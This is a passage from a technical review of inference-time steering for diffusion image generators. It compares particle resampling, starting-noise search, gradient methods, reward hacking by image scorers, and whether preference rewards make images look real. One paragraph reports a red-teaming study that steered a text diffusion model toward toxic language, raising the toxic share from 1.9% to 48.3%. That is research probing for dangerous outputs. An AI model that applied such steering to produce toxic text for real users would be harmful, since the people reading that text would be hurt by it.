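In Singh and colleagues' JPEG experiment, harsher selection increased both the reward and the drift from ordinary images. Compared with the unsteered model, best-of-N raised the compression reward by 23% and FID, their measure of drift, by 10%. CoDe raised them by 65% and 112%, and SVDD by 83% and 186%. In their timing test, an image took 14 seconds without steering, 267 with best-of-N, 489 with CoDe and 1,399 with SVDD. CoDe's advantage was clearest in a toy problem with points on a plane, where it used 2 to 10 continuations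 to match the trade-off between reward and drift that best-of-N needed 30 to 500 samples to reach.

### Learning from cheap previews

LiDAR, the method from Kim and colleagues, does its scoring before the main run begins. It first makes 50 rough images for the prompt, each in five to eight steps, and scores them. The main run then moves toward the good ones and away from the bad ones. At each step, it adds a multiple of

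pull = Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ) · xᵢ / σ²

Here xᵢ is the i-th rough image and σ is the current noise level. The weight wᵢ is larger when the current noisy array is close to xᵢ, and w′ᵢ is wᵢ multiplied by exp(λ · reward), where λ has the same role as β. Each set of weights is scaled to add up to one. If every rough image has the same reward, the two sets are equal and the pull is zero. Otherwise the array moves toward nearby images with high rewards. The formula needs no backward pass through any network, and the reward need not be differentiable.

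LiDAR does not copy particles, so it suits users who want several different pictures. Kim and colleagues generated four images per prompt with SDXL and averaged their GenEval scores. LiDAR raised the average from 54.5 to 58.5, and generating all four images took 98 seconds, compared with 42 without steering. A recent gradient method, DATE, reached 57.0 in 272 seconds. On an earlier FLUX generator, LiDAR used 100 rough images and raised the average from 64.5 to 66.7.

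### Copies that share a parent

Four final particles may not be four independent attempts. If copies of C fill all four places in the worked example, all four images come from the same starting noise and the same partly formed composition. Later noise can change textures and small objects, but the layout may already be fixed. Copies made later in sampling have less room to differ.

Gourabathina and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four particles and two rounds of resampling, then counted how many of the original particles still had descendants at the end. The average was 2.59 at β = 1, 1.41 at β = 5, and 1.06 at β = 20, where nearly every set came from one ancestor. Singhal and colleagues measured diversity as the average distance between the images' CLIP representations. On SDXL, four independent images scored 0.29. Feynman-Kac steering lowered this to 0.21 at β = 2 and 0.11 at β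 = 10.

A common safeguard is to resample only when a few particles hold most of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. The threshold is often half the number of particles. The four particles above have an effective sample size of about 1.8, so they are worth roughly two equally weighted particles. This is below the threshold of two, so they would be resampled.

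Losing variety can also make the final picture worse, which matters even to someone who wants a single picture and may not care that the rejected ones look alike. A final choice among four near-copies offers few real alternatives, whereas best-of-4 chooses among four separate compositions.

### TRAILMIX and the case for simple repetition

Gourabathina and colleagues designed their own method, TRAILMIX, to make early judgements more reliable and to avoid selecting harder than necessary. They first tested how well early scores predict success by running eight particles per prompt to the end on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without resampling. After 10 of 100 steps, ranking the particles by their clean estimates placed 54% of the eventual GenEval successes in the top four, compared with 50% by chance. Scoring a quick eight-step preview from each particle instead raised this to 62%. By step 80, both approaches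 placed about 68% in the top four.

TRAILMIX therefore scores previews at steps 10 and 80, discards the previews and resamples the original particles. Each time, it also picks the smallest β that brings the weighted average score up to a target. The four particles in the worked example have an unweighted average score of 0.5, so a target of 0.5 would need no steering, while a target of 0.76 would need a β of about 4. An average of 1.95 ancestors survived, more than with any fixed β of 2.5 or above.

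The comparison covered two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. Every selection method in the table below used ImageReward and a 100-step run with fresh noise, and returned one image per prompt. The methods also used the same starting noises where possible. Programs other than ImageReward then judged the images. GenEval uses an object detector and CLIP to check images from 553 prompts, and RareBench uses GPT-4o to judge images of unusual objects and combinations. PSP, a pruning method, starts with eight particles, cuts them to four and then two, and never copies any.

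| Method on SDXL | GenEval | RareBench, several objects | Network evaluations | Scoring calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 54.0 | 55.4 | 200 | 1 |
| SVDD | 56.2 | 58.3 | 794 | 396 |
| LiDAR | 59.5 | 53.0 | 1,600 | 54 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 61.4 | 60.0 | 800 | 24 |
| Best-of-4 | 63.0 | 62.7 | 800 | 4 |
| PSP | 65.2 | 63.3 | 800 | 14 |
| Best-of-8 | 69.2 | 62.7 | 1,600 | 8 |
| TRAILMIX | 69.4 | 69.0 | 928 | 12 |

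TRAILMIX matched best-of-8 on GenEval to within 0.2 points, or about one prompt, with 42% fewer network evaluations. It was clearly better on rare combinations of objects. But plain best-of-4 beat SVDD, LiDAR and Feynman-Kac steering on both benchmarks, using at most a handful more network evaluations than any of them.

Gourabathina and colleagues ran this test themselves, on generators from 2022 and 2023, and rival methods may do better when their own developers run them. LiDAR's result is a reason for caution because it fell below plain best-of-4 in this test, even though it also returned the best of four images. When Kim and colleagues added LiDAR to best-of-4 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ImageReward score rose from 0.74 to 0.97. Singhal and colleagues also ranked Feynman-Kac steering and best-of-4 on SDXL in the opposite order.

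A third group's results favor repetition. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, compared best-of-N sampling with Feynman-Kac steering on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On GenEval, best-of-4 scored 59.9 and steering with four particles scored 55.3. With eight of each, the scores were 67.0 and 63.0. Their own method, which learns over repeated runs where to send particles, scored 60.1 with eight particles in total, although it had the best ImageReward score.

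The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of method. When Gourabathina and colleagues replaced ImageReward with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that estimates whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, best-of-4 on SDXL rose from 63.0 to 68.3 with no extra network evaluations. Best-of-8 reached 73.5, compared with 68.8 for TRAILMIX. Simple repetition is therefore a strong baseline, and a more elaborate method should have to beat it with the same judge and the same number of network evaluations.

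Resampling becomes more useful with more particles. In Kim and colleagues' tests, picking the best particle after sequential Monte Carlo gave a lower ImageReward score than best-of-N with two or four images, but a higher score with eight or more. TRAILMIX did worse than best-of-2 when it had two particles, but with 16 it scored about as well on GenEval as best-of-N did with 64.

It can also help a great deal when the wanted property is rare and the score reflects partial progress. In the clearest example, Singhal and colleagues steered a text diffusion model toward toxic language to probe for dangerous behaviour. A held-out classifier labelled 1.9% of the unsteered passages toxic, about the same rate as correct layouts in the chair example. Best-of-8 raised the share to 10.8%, and Feynman-Kac steering with eight particles raised it to 48.3%. The classifier used for steering gave a graded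 score, so a passage could be copied more often for moving partway toward the target. A strict yes-or-no check on the chair's position would not favour a particle until it already had the layout right.

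## Steering by choosing the starting noise

Resampling can only choose among the pictures its particles are already forming. If all four particles are forming pictures with the chair on the right, copying the best one will not move the chair to the left. The methods below instead search for better starting noise.

### What the starting noise decides

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, measured how much the starting noise matters compared with the prompt. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 synthetic pictures of objects on a plain grey background, then paired each of 100 starting noises with 3,000 prompts asking for between 1 and 50 objects, which gave 300,000 images. Each noise tended to produce a particular number of objects. When the prompts asked for 30 to 50, half the images clustered around a few counts that depended on the noise. With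 the same noise, objects also appeared in nearly the same places whatever the prompt. The noise seemed to set where objects could appear, while the prompt mostly determined what appeared there.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues marked a box for each wanted object, shrank the noise inside the boxes to a tenth of its size, and trained the generator on noise prepared this way. The generator then drew exactly the right number of objects 85.3% of the time, up from 20.0%. Training with prompts that described every object one by one raised accuracy only to 25.8%. In more natural scenes with two to six objects, a gentler change to the noise raised accuracy from 74.8% to 86.3%. Because the extra training makes a generator rely more on the noise, the effect may be weaker in FLUX as released.

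*The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models* (2024) traces the positions of objects to small patches of the starting noise that are statistical outliers. An object detector trained on pure noise can learn to find these patches before an image is generated. The prompt can still override the noise. In an example from *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024), the starting noise suited a lion or another cat. The generator failed to turn it into a laptop without classifier-free guidance, but drew the laptop with guidance, despite the rough cat layout in the noise.

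### Why late steering is weak

In samplers that add fresh noise, a reward can still change the picture partway through, but its influence fades. Yoon and colleagues explain this with the guided step that particle methods such as TDS use. Besides the ordinary denoising, each step adds two things to the array:

push from the reward = g² · β∇r · Δt

random part = g · √Δt · z

Here ∇r is the gradient of the reward, Δt is the step length, and z is the fresh noise. The factor g sets how random the sampler is at each step, and it falls toward zero as the image nears completion. Halving g halves the random part and cuts the push to a quarter, so the reward can hardly change the image in the last steps.

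Moving from one solution to another also becomes harder as sampling proceeds. Early on, a modest change to a noisy array can turn one arrangement of furniture into another. Near the end, a particle is unlikely to cross between the two arrangements, because the arrays in between would show something like two half-formed chairs, which the generator almost never produces.

In Gourabathina and colleagues' tests, images matched their prompts modestly better when resampling began earlier, with the number of rounds held equal. But early resampling cannot help if no particle begins near a solution. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* treats the lack of good starting particles as a more serious problem than the fading push. If one starting noise in 1,000 leads to the right layout, a set of 40 particles has only about a 4% chance of including one.

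### Searching over noises

The simplest remedy is to score many starting noises and keep the best. Best-of-N scores the finished picture from each noise. Top-K-of-N uses less compute: it runs the network once per noise, scores the resulting estimate of the clean image, and passes the K best noises to a particle method.

Drawing each starting noise independently makes no use of earlier scores, so other methods search near noises that have already scored well. Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026), in *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*, balance wide exploration with local refinement and use only the scores of finished outputs. They report better results than both other methods that optimize the starting noise and methods that optimize the noise at every step. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) limits the search to the noise's low-frequency part, its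 broad, smooth patterns. If those patterns determine most of the image's layout, the search can adjust far fewer numbers.

Noise trajectory search, which Ramesh and Mardani (2025) introduced in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, extends the search to the fresh noise. At every denoising step, it proceeds as follows:

1. The sampler draws a random noise as its current favourite.
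2. It makes four candidates. Each has a 40% chance of being a completely new random noise and otherwise lies close to the favourite.
3. It uses each candidate to take a trial step, forms the clean estimate and scores it. The best candidate becomes the new favourite.
4. After 20 rounds of this, it takes the real step with the final favourite.

The reward does not have to be differentiable. The first tests used a generator that makes 64×64-pixel pictures in 18 steps. The reward was the probability a classifier gave to the requested class, averaged over 36 images.

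| Method | Class probability | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.38 | 18 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.55 | 72 |
| Local search only | 0.63 | 1,440 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.97 | 3,888 |
| Noise trajectory search | 0.99 | 1,440 |

Monte Carlo tree search tries many sequences of noises but chooses from only four fixed candidates at each step. Local search is noise trajectory search without the occasional completely new noises, so those noises account for the rise from 0.63 to 0.99. The comparison with best-of-4 is less informative, because 1,440 evaluations would have been enough for best-of-80. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, noise trajectory search raised the CLIP score from 0.246 to 0.297, compared with 0.267 for best-of-4.

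Ramesh and Mardani found that refining the best noise so far helped mainly in the middle of the run, while in the earliest steps a completely new noise always did better. Restricting the 20 rounds to the middle noise levels more than halved the computation and changed the rewards by no more than 0.04.

The search also raised rewards in unintended ways. When the reward favoured files that compress well, the search blurred the picture, shrank or hid the subject, or turned a photographic style into a cartoon. The brightness reward sometimes produced a plain white image when the candidates could be too far from the favourite.

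### ReNO: following the gradient back to the noise

A gradient can replace much of this trial and error, but it has to pass through the whole sampling run to reach the starting noise. Over dozens of steps, it can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The calculation also needs a lot of memory. DOODL, an early method of this kind, needed about 20 minutes and 40 GB of graphics memory to optimize one picture with 50-step Stable Diffusion 2.1.

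Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, avoided the long chain by using generators distilled to make a picture in a single step. Their method generates an image, scores it, works out the gradient of the score with respect to the starting noise, and moves the noise uphill:

x′ = x + η · ∇[K(x) + λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + λ₃r₃ + λ₄r₄]

Here x is the starting noise and η is the size of the move. The four rewards are ImageReward, PickScore, another preference model called HPSv2, and CLIP, each with its own weight λ. ReNO repeats the update 50 times and returns the highest-scoring image generated along the way.

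The term K(x) keeps the noise at a normal length. The length of an array is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In an array of d random numbers from a standard bell curve, the length is almost always close to √d. For the 65,536 numbers in a FLUX array, that is 256, and the typical deviation is less than 1. The generator has seen only noise of about this length, so it tends to make poor pictures from anything much longer or shorter. Eyring and colleagues use

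K(x) = (d − 1) · log(length) − length²/2

which is highest when the length is √(d − 1). They also limit the size of each gradient.

ReNO raised the GenEval score of SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 49 to 62. It raised the score of the distilled generator FLUX-schnell from 64 to 72, above the slower FLUX-dev's 68. SD-Turbo's counting score rose from 38 to 60, but its score for placing objects correctly relative to one another rose only from 7 to 12. Eyring and colleagues suspect that the reward models are poor at judging how the parts of a scene fit together, since very different generators ended up with similar scores.

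People also preferred the results in paid online comparisons. SD-Turbo with ReNO won more than 60% of the time against SDXL running 50 steps. With ReNO, the stronger one-step generator HyperSDXL won 54% of its comparisons with Stable Diffusion 3.

Unlike resampling, ReNO did not make the pictures more alike, because it improves each run's starting noise separately and never replaces one run with another. Eyring and colleagues generated images from 50 starting noises per prompt and measured their similarity with DINO, a vision network. On SD-Turbo, ReNO lowered the average similarity from 0.77 to 0.71.

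The optimization takes 20 to 50 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. It needs 15 GB of memory for SD-Turbo and 50 GB for FLUX-schnell. The rewards must also be differentiable.

*Noise-Level Diffusion Guidance* (Mannering, Huang and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) improves the starting noise without a reward. It runs the generator on the noise with and without the prompt and uses the difference between the predictions to adjust the noise. It repeats this several times, restoring the noise to its normal length after each adjustment. The method needs no backward pass, but it can only strengthen the prompt's effect on the image.

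### Drawing noise from a reward-weighted distribution

ReNO climbs toward a high score and has to stop before it starts to exploit the reward models. Another approach applies the reward-tilted distribution to the noise itself:

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(β · r(clean estimate from x)) / Z

Here p(x) is the ordinary bell-curve distribution of starting noise. Samples from p* tend to lead to high scores while still resembling ordinary starting noise. Yoon and colleagues built Ψ-Sampler to draw such samples and pass them to a particle method. The approach needs a usable estimate of the clean image from pure noise, so it suits distilled models best.

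The standard tool for drawing from a distribution like this is Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from one noise, proposes a change, and then accepts or rejects the proposal by a rule that makes the chain visit each region as often as p* requires. A common version, MALA, proposes

x′ = (1 − ε/2) · x + (ε/2) · β∇r + √ε · z

where ε is the step size and z is new random noise. The first term pulls the array toward zero, the second pushes it toward a higher reward, and the third keeps it exploring.

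This proposal fails with 65,536 numbers because it gives each entry slightly too much variance. At ε = 0.5 and with no reward, each new entry is 0.75 times the old one plus 0.71 times a random number, so its variance is 0.56 + 0.50 = 1.06 instead of 1. That error would hardly matter in an array of two numbers, but across 65,536 it increases the array's Euclidean length from 256 to about 264, roughly eleven standard deviations above normal. The probability of accepting the proposal is then about e⁻²⁵⁶, or one in 10¹¹¹, so in practice the chain never moves. A much smaller step fixes the acceptance rate, but then the chain barely explores. In theory, the step has to shrink with the cube root of the number of dimensions.

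Ψ-Sampler uses a different proposal, the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson Langevin algorithm (pCNL):

x′ = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) · (z + (√ε/2) · β∇r)

ρ = (1 − ε/4) / (1 + ε/4)

At ε = 0.5, ρ is about 0.78 and √(1 − ρ²) is about 0.63. Their squares add up to one before rounding, so mixing old and new noise in these proportions gives another array of ordinary noise, however many entries it has. If the reward were flat, the chain could accept every proposal. Suppose one entry is 1.00, its new random number is 0.50 and its value of β∇r is 0.20. The new entry is 0.78 × 1.00 + 0.63 × (0.50 + 0.35 × 0.20), or about 1.14. Without the reward, it would be about 1.09.

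The reward's push does disturb the balance, so each proposal still has to pass an accept-reject check. The sampler calculates

ratio = [p*(x′) · chance of proposing x from x′] / [p*(x) · chance of proposing x′ from x]

If the ratio is one or more, the chain moves to x′. If it is 0.3, the chain has a 30% chance of moving and otherwise stays where it is for another step. The ratio includes the two proposal probabilities to correct for the gradient, which makes some moves more likely than their reverses.

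Yoon and colleagues discard the first part of the chain, which still depends on its starting point, and take noises at regular intervals from the rest, because neighbouring ones are too similar. They use these noises as the initial particles for TDS, which then runs as usual.

### The tests on FLUX

Yoon and colleagues tested the method on FLUX-schnell with three tasks:

- **Layout:** placing objects inside given boxes, in 50 cases. The reward was the overlap between the requested boxes and those an object detector found. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match.
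- **Counting:** drawing a requested number of objects, up to 90, in 40 cases. The reward came from a program that estimates counts.
- **Visual appeal:** making attractive pictures from 45 animal names, with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward.

Every particle method had a budget of 1,000 network evaluations for each of the layout and counting tasks and 500 for visual appeal. For the first two tasks, TDS ran 40 particles for 25 steps, while Ψ-Sampler used 500 evaluations on the chain and the other 500 on 20 particles. Top-K-of-N and MALA in the table also split their budgets in half and passed their starting noises to TDS. A held-out detector checked the layouts, and a held-out counting program checked the counts.

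| Measure | DPS | TDS | Top-K-of-N | MALA | Ψ-Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout overlap, steering reward | 0.166 | 0.417 | 0.425 | 0.401 | 0.467 |
| Layout overlap, held-out | 0.215 | 0.402 | 0.427 | 0.401 | 0.471 |
| Exact counts, held-out | 0% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 32.5% |
| Average miscount, held-out | 15.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Aesthetic score, steering reward | 6.14 | 6.85 | 6.88 | 6.91 | 7.01 |

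Ψ-Sampler scored best on every measure here, and its layout gains also appeared with a detector it had not steered toward. DPS followed a single picture for 50 steps, so its low scores partly reflect having much less computation than the other methods, which shared an equal budget. Ψ-Sampler got the exact count right in only two more pictures than TDS, 13 against 11. The average miscount is stronger evidence because it uses the size of every error. Equal numbers of evaluations also do not mean equal time, since each pCNL proposal needs a backward pass and scoring a noise for Top-K-of-N does not.

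Other methods beat Ψ-Sampler on VQAScore, a held-out measure that uses a vision-language model to check whether the picture matches the prompt. Top-K-of-N scored higher for layout (0.855 against 0.810) and counting (0.960 against 0.951), and TDS scored higher for visual appeal (0.970 against 0.963). With SANA-Sprint, another few-step generator, Ψ-Sampler again had the best steering rewards, but its aesthetic lead over Top-K-of-N was only 7.47 to 7.45, and TDS had a better held-out ImageReward score on the counting task.

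Splitting the budget evenly was reasonable but not always best. Using three quarters of it on the starting noise left only 10 particles and reduced layout overlap to 0.433. Using one quarter gave an overlap of 0.454 and slightly improved the steering rewards for counting and visual appeal.

The "fine-grained control" that Yoon and colleagues describe therefore meant control over layout, the number of objects and visual appeal. A picture can be appealing without looking real, and no task measured whether a picture could pass for a real photograph or resembled a particular person, so the tests do not bear directly on their warning about "hyper-realistic fake imagery".

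### Escaping dead ends and doing without gradients

Even in few dimensions, a chain can get stuck. It might find a noise that puts two of four objects in their boxes, while every small change makes the score worse. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling* addresses this with PATHS, which runs several pCNL chains at once at different steering strengths, for example full, half, a quarter and an eighth. The weakly steered chains move more freely. Every few steps, neighbouring chains may swap their noises, so the fully steered chain can continue from a promising layout that another chain found. With the same number of reward evaluations, PATHS outperformed Ψ-Sampler on layout and counting, especially for complicated prompts.

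Both methods need a differentiable reward. *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (Chang and Ye, 2026) removes that requirement with a method called ZeNOVA. It makes several random changes to the starting noise, scores the resulting pictures, and moves toward an average of the changes weighted by exp(β · score). If β is 4 and one of ten changes puts the chair on the left, that change gets 86% of the weight. If all ten fail, the weights are equal and the average gives no useful direction. ZeNOVA therefore begins with large changes, which explore more widely, and gradually shrinks them.

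An estimate from so few trials is crude when the array has tens of thousands of entries. Chang and Ye found that using such estimates in place of real gradients often made the noise drift away from its normal length until the picture collapsed. ZeNOVA therefore updates the array's direction and length separately, and can take much smaller steps in length. Early in the run, it also occasionally tries completely new noises. ZeNOVA achieved higher rewards than every other gradient-free method in their tests, which included counting objects and rendering legible text.

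All these searches start again for every picture. In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and Ye (2026) train a separate network that corrects the starting noise once per picture and leaves the generator unchanged. But the network must first be trained with the chosen reward.

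## What rewards measure and whether steering makes images look more real

All these searches push the picture toward whatever the scoring program rates highly, so the results depend on what that program has learned. Most of the popular scorers were trained on people's choices between AI-generated images, so they learned little about what a real photograph looks like.

### The main kinds of reward

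Steering papers mostly rely on a few ready-made scorers. For example, Jeon and Kim steered current FLUX.2 models with PickScore (2023) and the LAION aesthetic predictor (2022). *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the common scorers work.

| Property | Scorer | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt match | CLIP | A network that learned to pair images with their captions |
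| Prompt match | VQAScore | A question-answering model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows the prompt |
| Human preference | PickScore | CLIP, retrained on the choices of web-app users who typed a prompt and picked the image they liked better |
| Human preference | ImageReward | Annotators who rated Stable Diffusion images for prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them |
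| Human preference | HPSv2 | CLIP, retrained on rankings of images from ten generators, in which quality took precedence over prompt match |
| Visual appeal | LAION aesthetic predictor | A simple formula applied to CLIP's description of the image, with no access to the prompt |

Layout and counting rewards come from programs made to analyse photographs. Object detectors are trained on pictures in which people have drawn and labelled a box around each object, and counting programs are trained on pictures with known counts. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes object detectors as a common way to reward composition. Rewards for likeness to a reference face, which is also a published research task, come from the face recognition networks mentioned earlier.

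Preference scorers are only moderately good at predicting which images people prefer. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on four collections of human comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time. On average, ImageReward picked the preferred image 65% of the time, PickScore 69% and HPSv2 70%. HPSv3, a newer version built on a large vision-language model, reached 75%. People also disagree with one another. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites annotator agreement rates of 66% for ImageReward's test set and 60% for HPSv2's. A steering method that searches for the highest score will therefore find images that the scorer overrates as well as images that people would like.

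Liu and colleagues also built a scorer, DiNa-LRM, that reads the noisy array directly. They trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons, adding noise to both images in each pair. It predicted people's choices about 71% of the time and worked best at moderate noise levels. With a scorer like this, steering could skip both the clean estimate and the decoder. But Liu and colleagues tested it only for retraining, and it works only with generators that use the same compressed array format.

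### How a score rises while the picture gets worse

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, give examples of reward hacking from sampling-time steering. They tested Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which follows the gradient of the reward back to the noise. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward and a fly as the requested subject, DNO produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. The predictor does not take the prompt as input, so leaving out the fly did not lower the score. With a reward for darkness, DNO made an almost completely black picture that left out the white cat in the prompt. With a reward for small file sizes, a blue pig faded into a nearly blank image.

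Zhai and colleagues explain that scorers learn to rate the kinds of images a generator normally makes and become unreliable on other kinds. Optimizing the noise can push the generator toward those unfamiliar images.

Held-out rewards can reveal the problem. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), researchers optimized the starting noise for the aesthetic score with no safeguard, and the held-out ImageReward and HPSv2 scores steadily fell as the aesthetic score rose. This check works less well when the scorers share a bias, as they may, because many are derived from CLIP.

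Milder reward hacking can look like a stylistic choice. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with reddish tones, PickScore to those with purple tones and ImageReward to those with overexposed areas. They also cite earlier findings that such scorers favour smooth images with little detail. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) finds a preference for sharp detail, bright lighting, high contrast and compositions centred on people. The two accounts disagree about detail, perhaps because they examined different scorers, but neither describes a preference for ordinary photographs.

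### Limiting the damage

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the only goal is to maximise average reward, the ideal generator puts all its probability on the highest-scoring image for each prompt, so it produces the same image every time. This is the reward-tilted distribution with an infinite steering strength β.

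A finite β limits hacking. Suppose the one-in-a-million layout from the earlier example, which reached about 2% of the output at β = 10, were instead a kind of broken image that the scorer overrates by one point. Under exact steering, such images would make up 0.005% of the output at β = 4, but 99.8% at β = 20. Moderate steering therefore keeps such rare exploits uncommon in the output, but it cannot help much with a bias that affects common images, such as a preference for purple, because the generator already makes plenty of purple pictures.

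This protection also depends on the method sampling from the tilted distribution. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that practical retraining methods often change the generator's path directly instead. This can produce images the original model would not have made, with artefacts and distortions. They add that the damage is easy to see when the reward only checks whether lettering in the image is correct, but harder to notice with PickScore because the pictures still look good.

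Regularisation adds an explicit penalty for moving away from the original generator. ReNO, for instance, keeps the starting noise at a normal length. Zhai and colleagues argue that restricting the noise is not enough, because a tiny change in noise can produce a very different picture. Their method, MIRA, penalizes changes in the output instead, by minimising

−reward + w · Σ σ² · (‖s₀‖² − ‖s‖²)

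The sum runs over the denoising steps, and σ² is the noise variance at each one. The array s is the network's estimate of the direction toward more probable images, and s₀ is the same estimate for a run from the original noise. A larger w keeps the picture closer to what the generator would have made anyway, so raising w has the opposite effect to raising β. The penalty stands in for the KL divergence between the two sets of possible images, which is too hard to compute. It is an imperfect substitute because it can be negative, unlike a KL divergence.

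In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DNO's images were much further from the base model's usual output than MIRA's (0.281 against 0.063 on a standard distance measure). MIRA reached lower aesthetic scores, but the 100 participants in a user study preferred its images to DNO's in 80% of comparisons. On SDXL, the figure was only 56%. MIRA also takes a lot of computation, because each image needs 50 rounds of optimization, and each round includes a 100-step sampling run.

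Some methods limit reward hacking without a separate penalty. Best-of-N, for example, can only pick from images that the base model made without steering. With equal running time and GPT-4o as the judge, MIRA beat best-of-50 in only 53% of aesthetic comparisons. It won 38% against DAS, the sequential Monte Carlo method.

Regularisation needs tuning, too. When Jena and colleagues retrained generators with a KL penalty, a penalty weight that worked for SDXL made Stable Diffusion 1.4 break down, and each setting they tried took 32 hours on an H100 graphics card. They recommend preserving variety by staying close to the original model in the early steps, which determine the overall image, and shifting to the reward-trained model later.

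### Do preference rewards make images look more real?

The best evidence from human raters, a study by Shen and colleagues, suggests that a higher preference score usually does not mean a more realistic picture. This weakens the case for Yoon and colleagues' warning about "hyper-realistic fake imagery". Shen and colleagues retrained FLUX.1-dev in several ways, each time with HPSv2.1 as the reward. Ten trained annotators, supported by three experts, then judged images from 500 prompts, with five people rating each prompt's images. The last two columns show how often they gave the top rating, "excellent".

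| Version of FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1, training reward | PickScore, held-out | Excellent realism | Excellent aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.289 | 22.67 | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 38.9% | 40.5% |

The four methods that simply maximised the preference score all raised both it and PickScore. But three of them made the images look less real, and the fourth, DRaFT-LV, made almost no difference. Shen and colleagues noticed excessive gloss and bright outlines in DanceGRPO's images. The aesthetic ratings did not improve either, even though the scorer had learned from people's preferences.

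SRPO, Shen and colleagues' own method, used the same scorer to rate each image against two versions of the prompt. One version added words for the wanted quality, such as "Realistic photo", and the other added words for the unwanted quality, such as "CG Render". The reward was the difference between the two scores. A general bias toward red or smooth skin raises both scores about equally, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it. Realism improved greatly, while the ordinary HPSv2.1 score did not change.

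Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, offer contrary evidence. They also retrained FLUX.1-dev, then had GPT-5 choose which looked more realistic, a generated image or a real photograph. GPT-5 chose the original model's image 13% of the time, compared with 19% after training on HPSv2.1 and 23% after training on PickScore. However, a separate detector, which estimates whether an image is real, rated images from both retrained versions as slightly less likely to be real than the original's. Ye and colleagues also saw a drift toward cartoonish or artistic styles, and skin that still looked oily. Shen and colleagues' human ratings are better evidence of how people see the images.

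Ye and colleagues note that a candid snapshot can be highly realistic and still get a low preference score because it isn't attractive. A blurry phone picture of a street corner may be entirely believable, but few people would choose it over a well-lit, carefully composed scene. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) also report that most of the preference models they studied had trained only on AI-generated images. The exception was HPSv3, which had also trained on real images.

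Preference scorers can also miss obvious faults. *PortraitGen* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated portrait with badly deformed hands that several scorers rated above a real photograph. Mannering and colleagues compared an "attractive" face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, with an "unattractive" one from GPT-Image-2, released in 2026. All four preference models they tried scored the older generator's face higher despite its visible flaws.

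All of this evidence about realism comes from retraining or from scoring finished images. Steering with the same scorers would presumably shift images in the same direction, though weak steering would shift them less. Zhai and colleagues report that optimizing the noise for a reward often produces unnatural, oversaturated, high-contrast images. The human comparisons that ReNO won, described earlier, measured which picture people preferred, so they do not settle whether the pictures looked more like photographs.

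### Rewards for realism itself

Researchers have also used realism itself as a training reward. RealGen does this by retraining the generator, and it adds a language model that rewrites the user's prompt with more detail. GPT-5 preferred RealGen's images to real photographs about 50% of the time, compared with 13% for its base model. Without the prompt rewriting, the figure was 43%. The real photographs came from the internet, including free stock-photo sites. A result near 50% means that GPT-5 had no overall preference, which is weaker than showing that people cannot tell the two apart.

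PortraitGen also retrains the generator. Li and colleagues taught one scorer to spot the more artificial-looking of two portraits, and another to grade content, clarity, colour and composition. During training, they added a real photograph to each group of generated images so that the generator could learn from it. Five undergraduates compared 100 pairs of images and favoured PortraitGen over both FLUX.1-dev and DanceGRPO for realism. The panel was very small, and the pairs came from only one kind of picture.

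An ablation test, in which Li and colleagues removed parts of the method, suggests that the scorers were not enough by themselves. Their content grade, which penalizes visible AI artefacts, runs from 0 to 2. The original FLUX.1-dev scored 0.63. Training with the new scorers but without real photographs lowered this to 0.51, while the full method raised it to 0.97. The grade comes from one of the scorers used in training, so the gain to 0.97 may overstate the improvement. The drop to 0.51 is stronger evidence, because training with a scorer would normally raise its grade. Li and colleagues think the generated images in each group were too alike for the scorers to separate.

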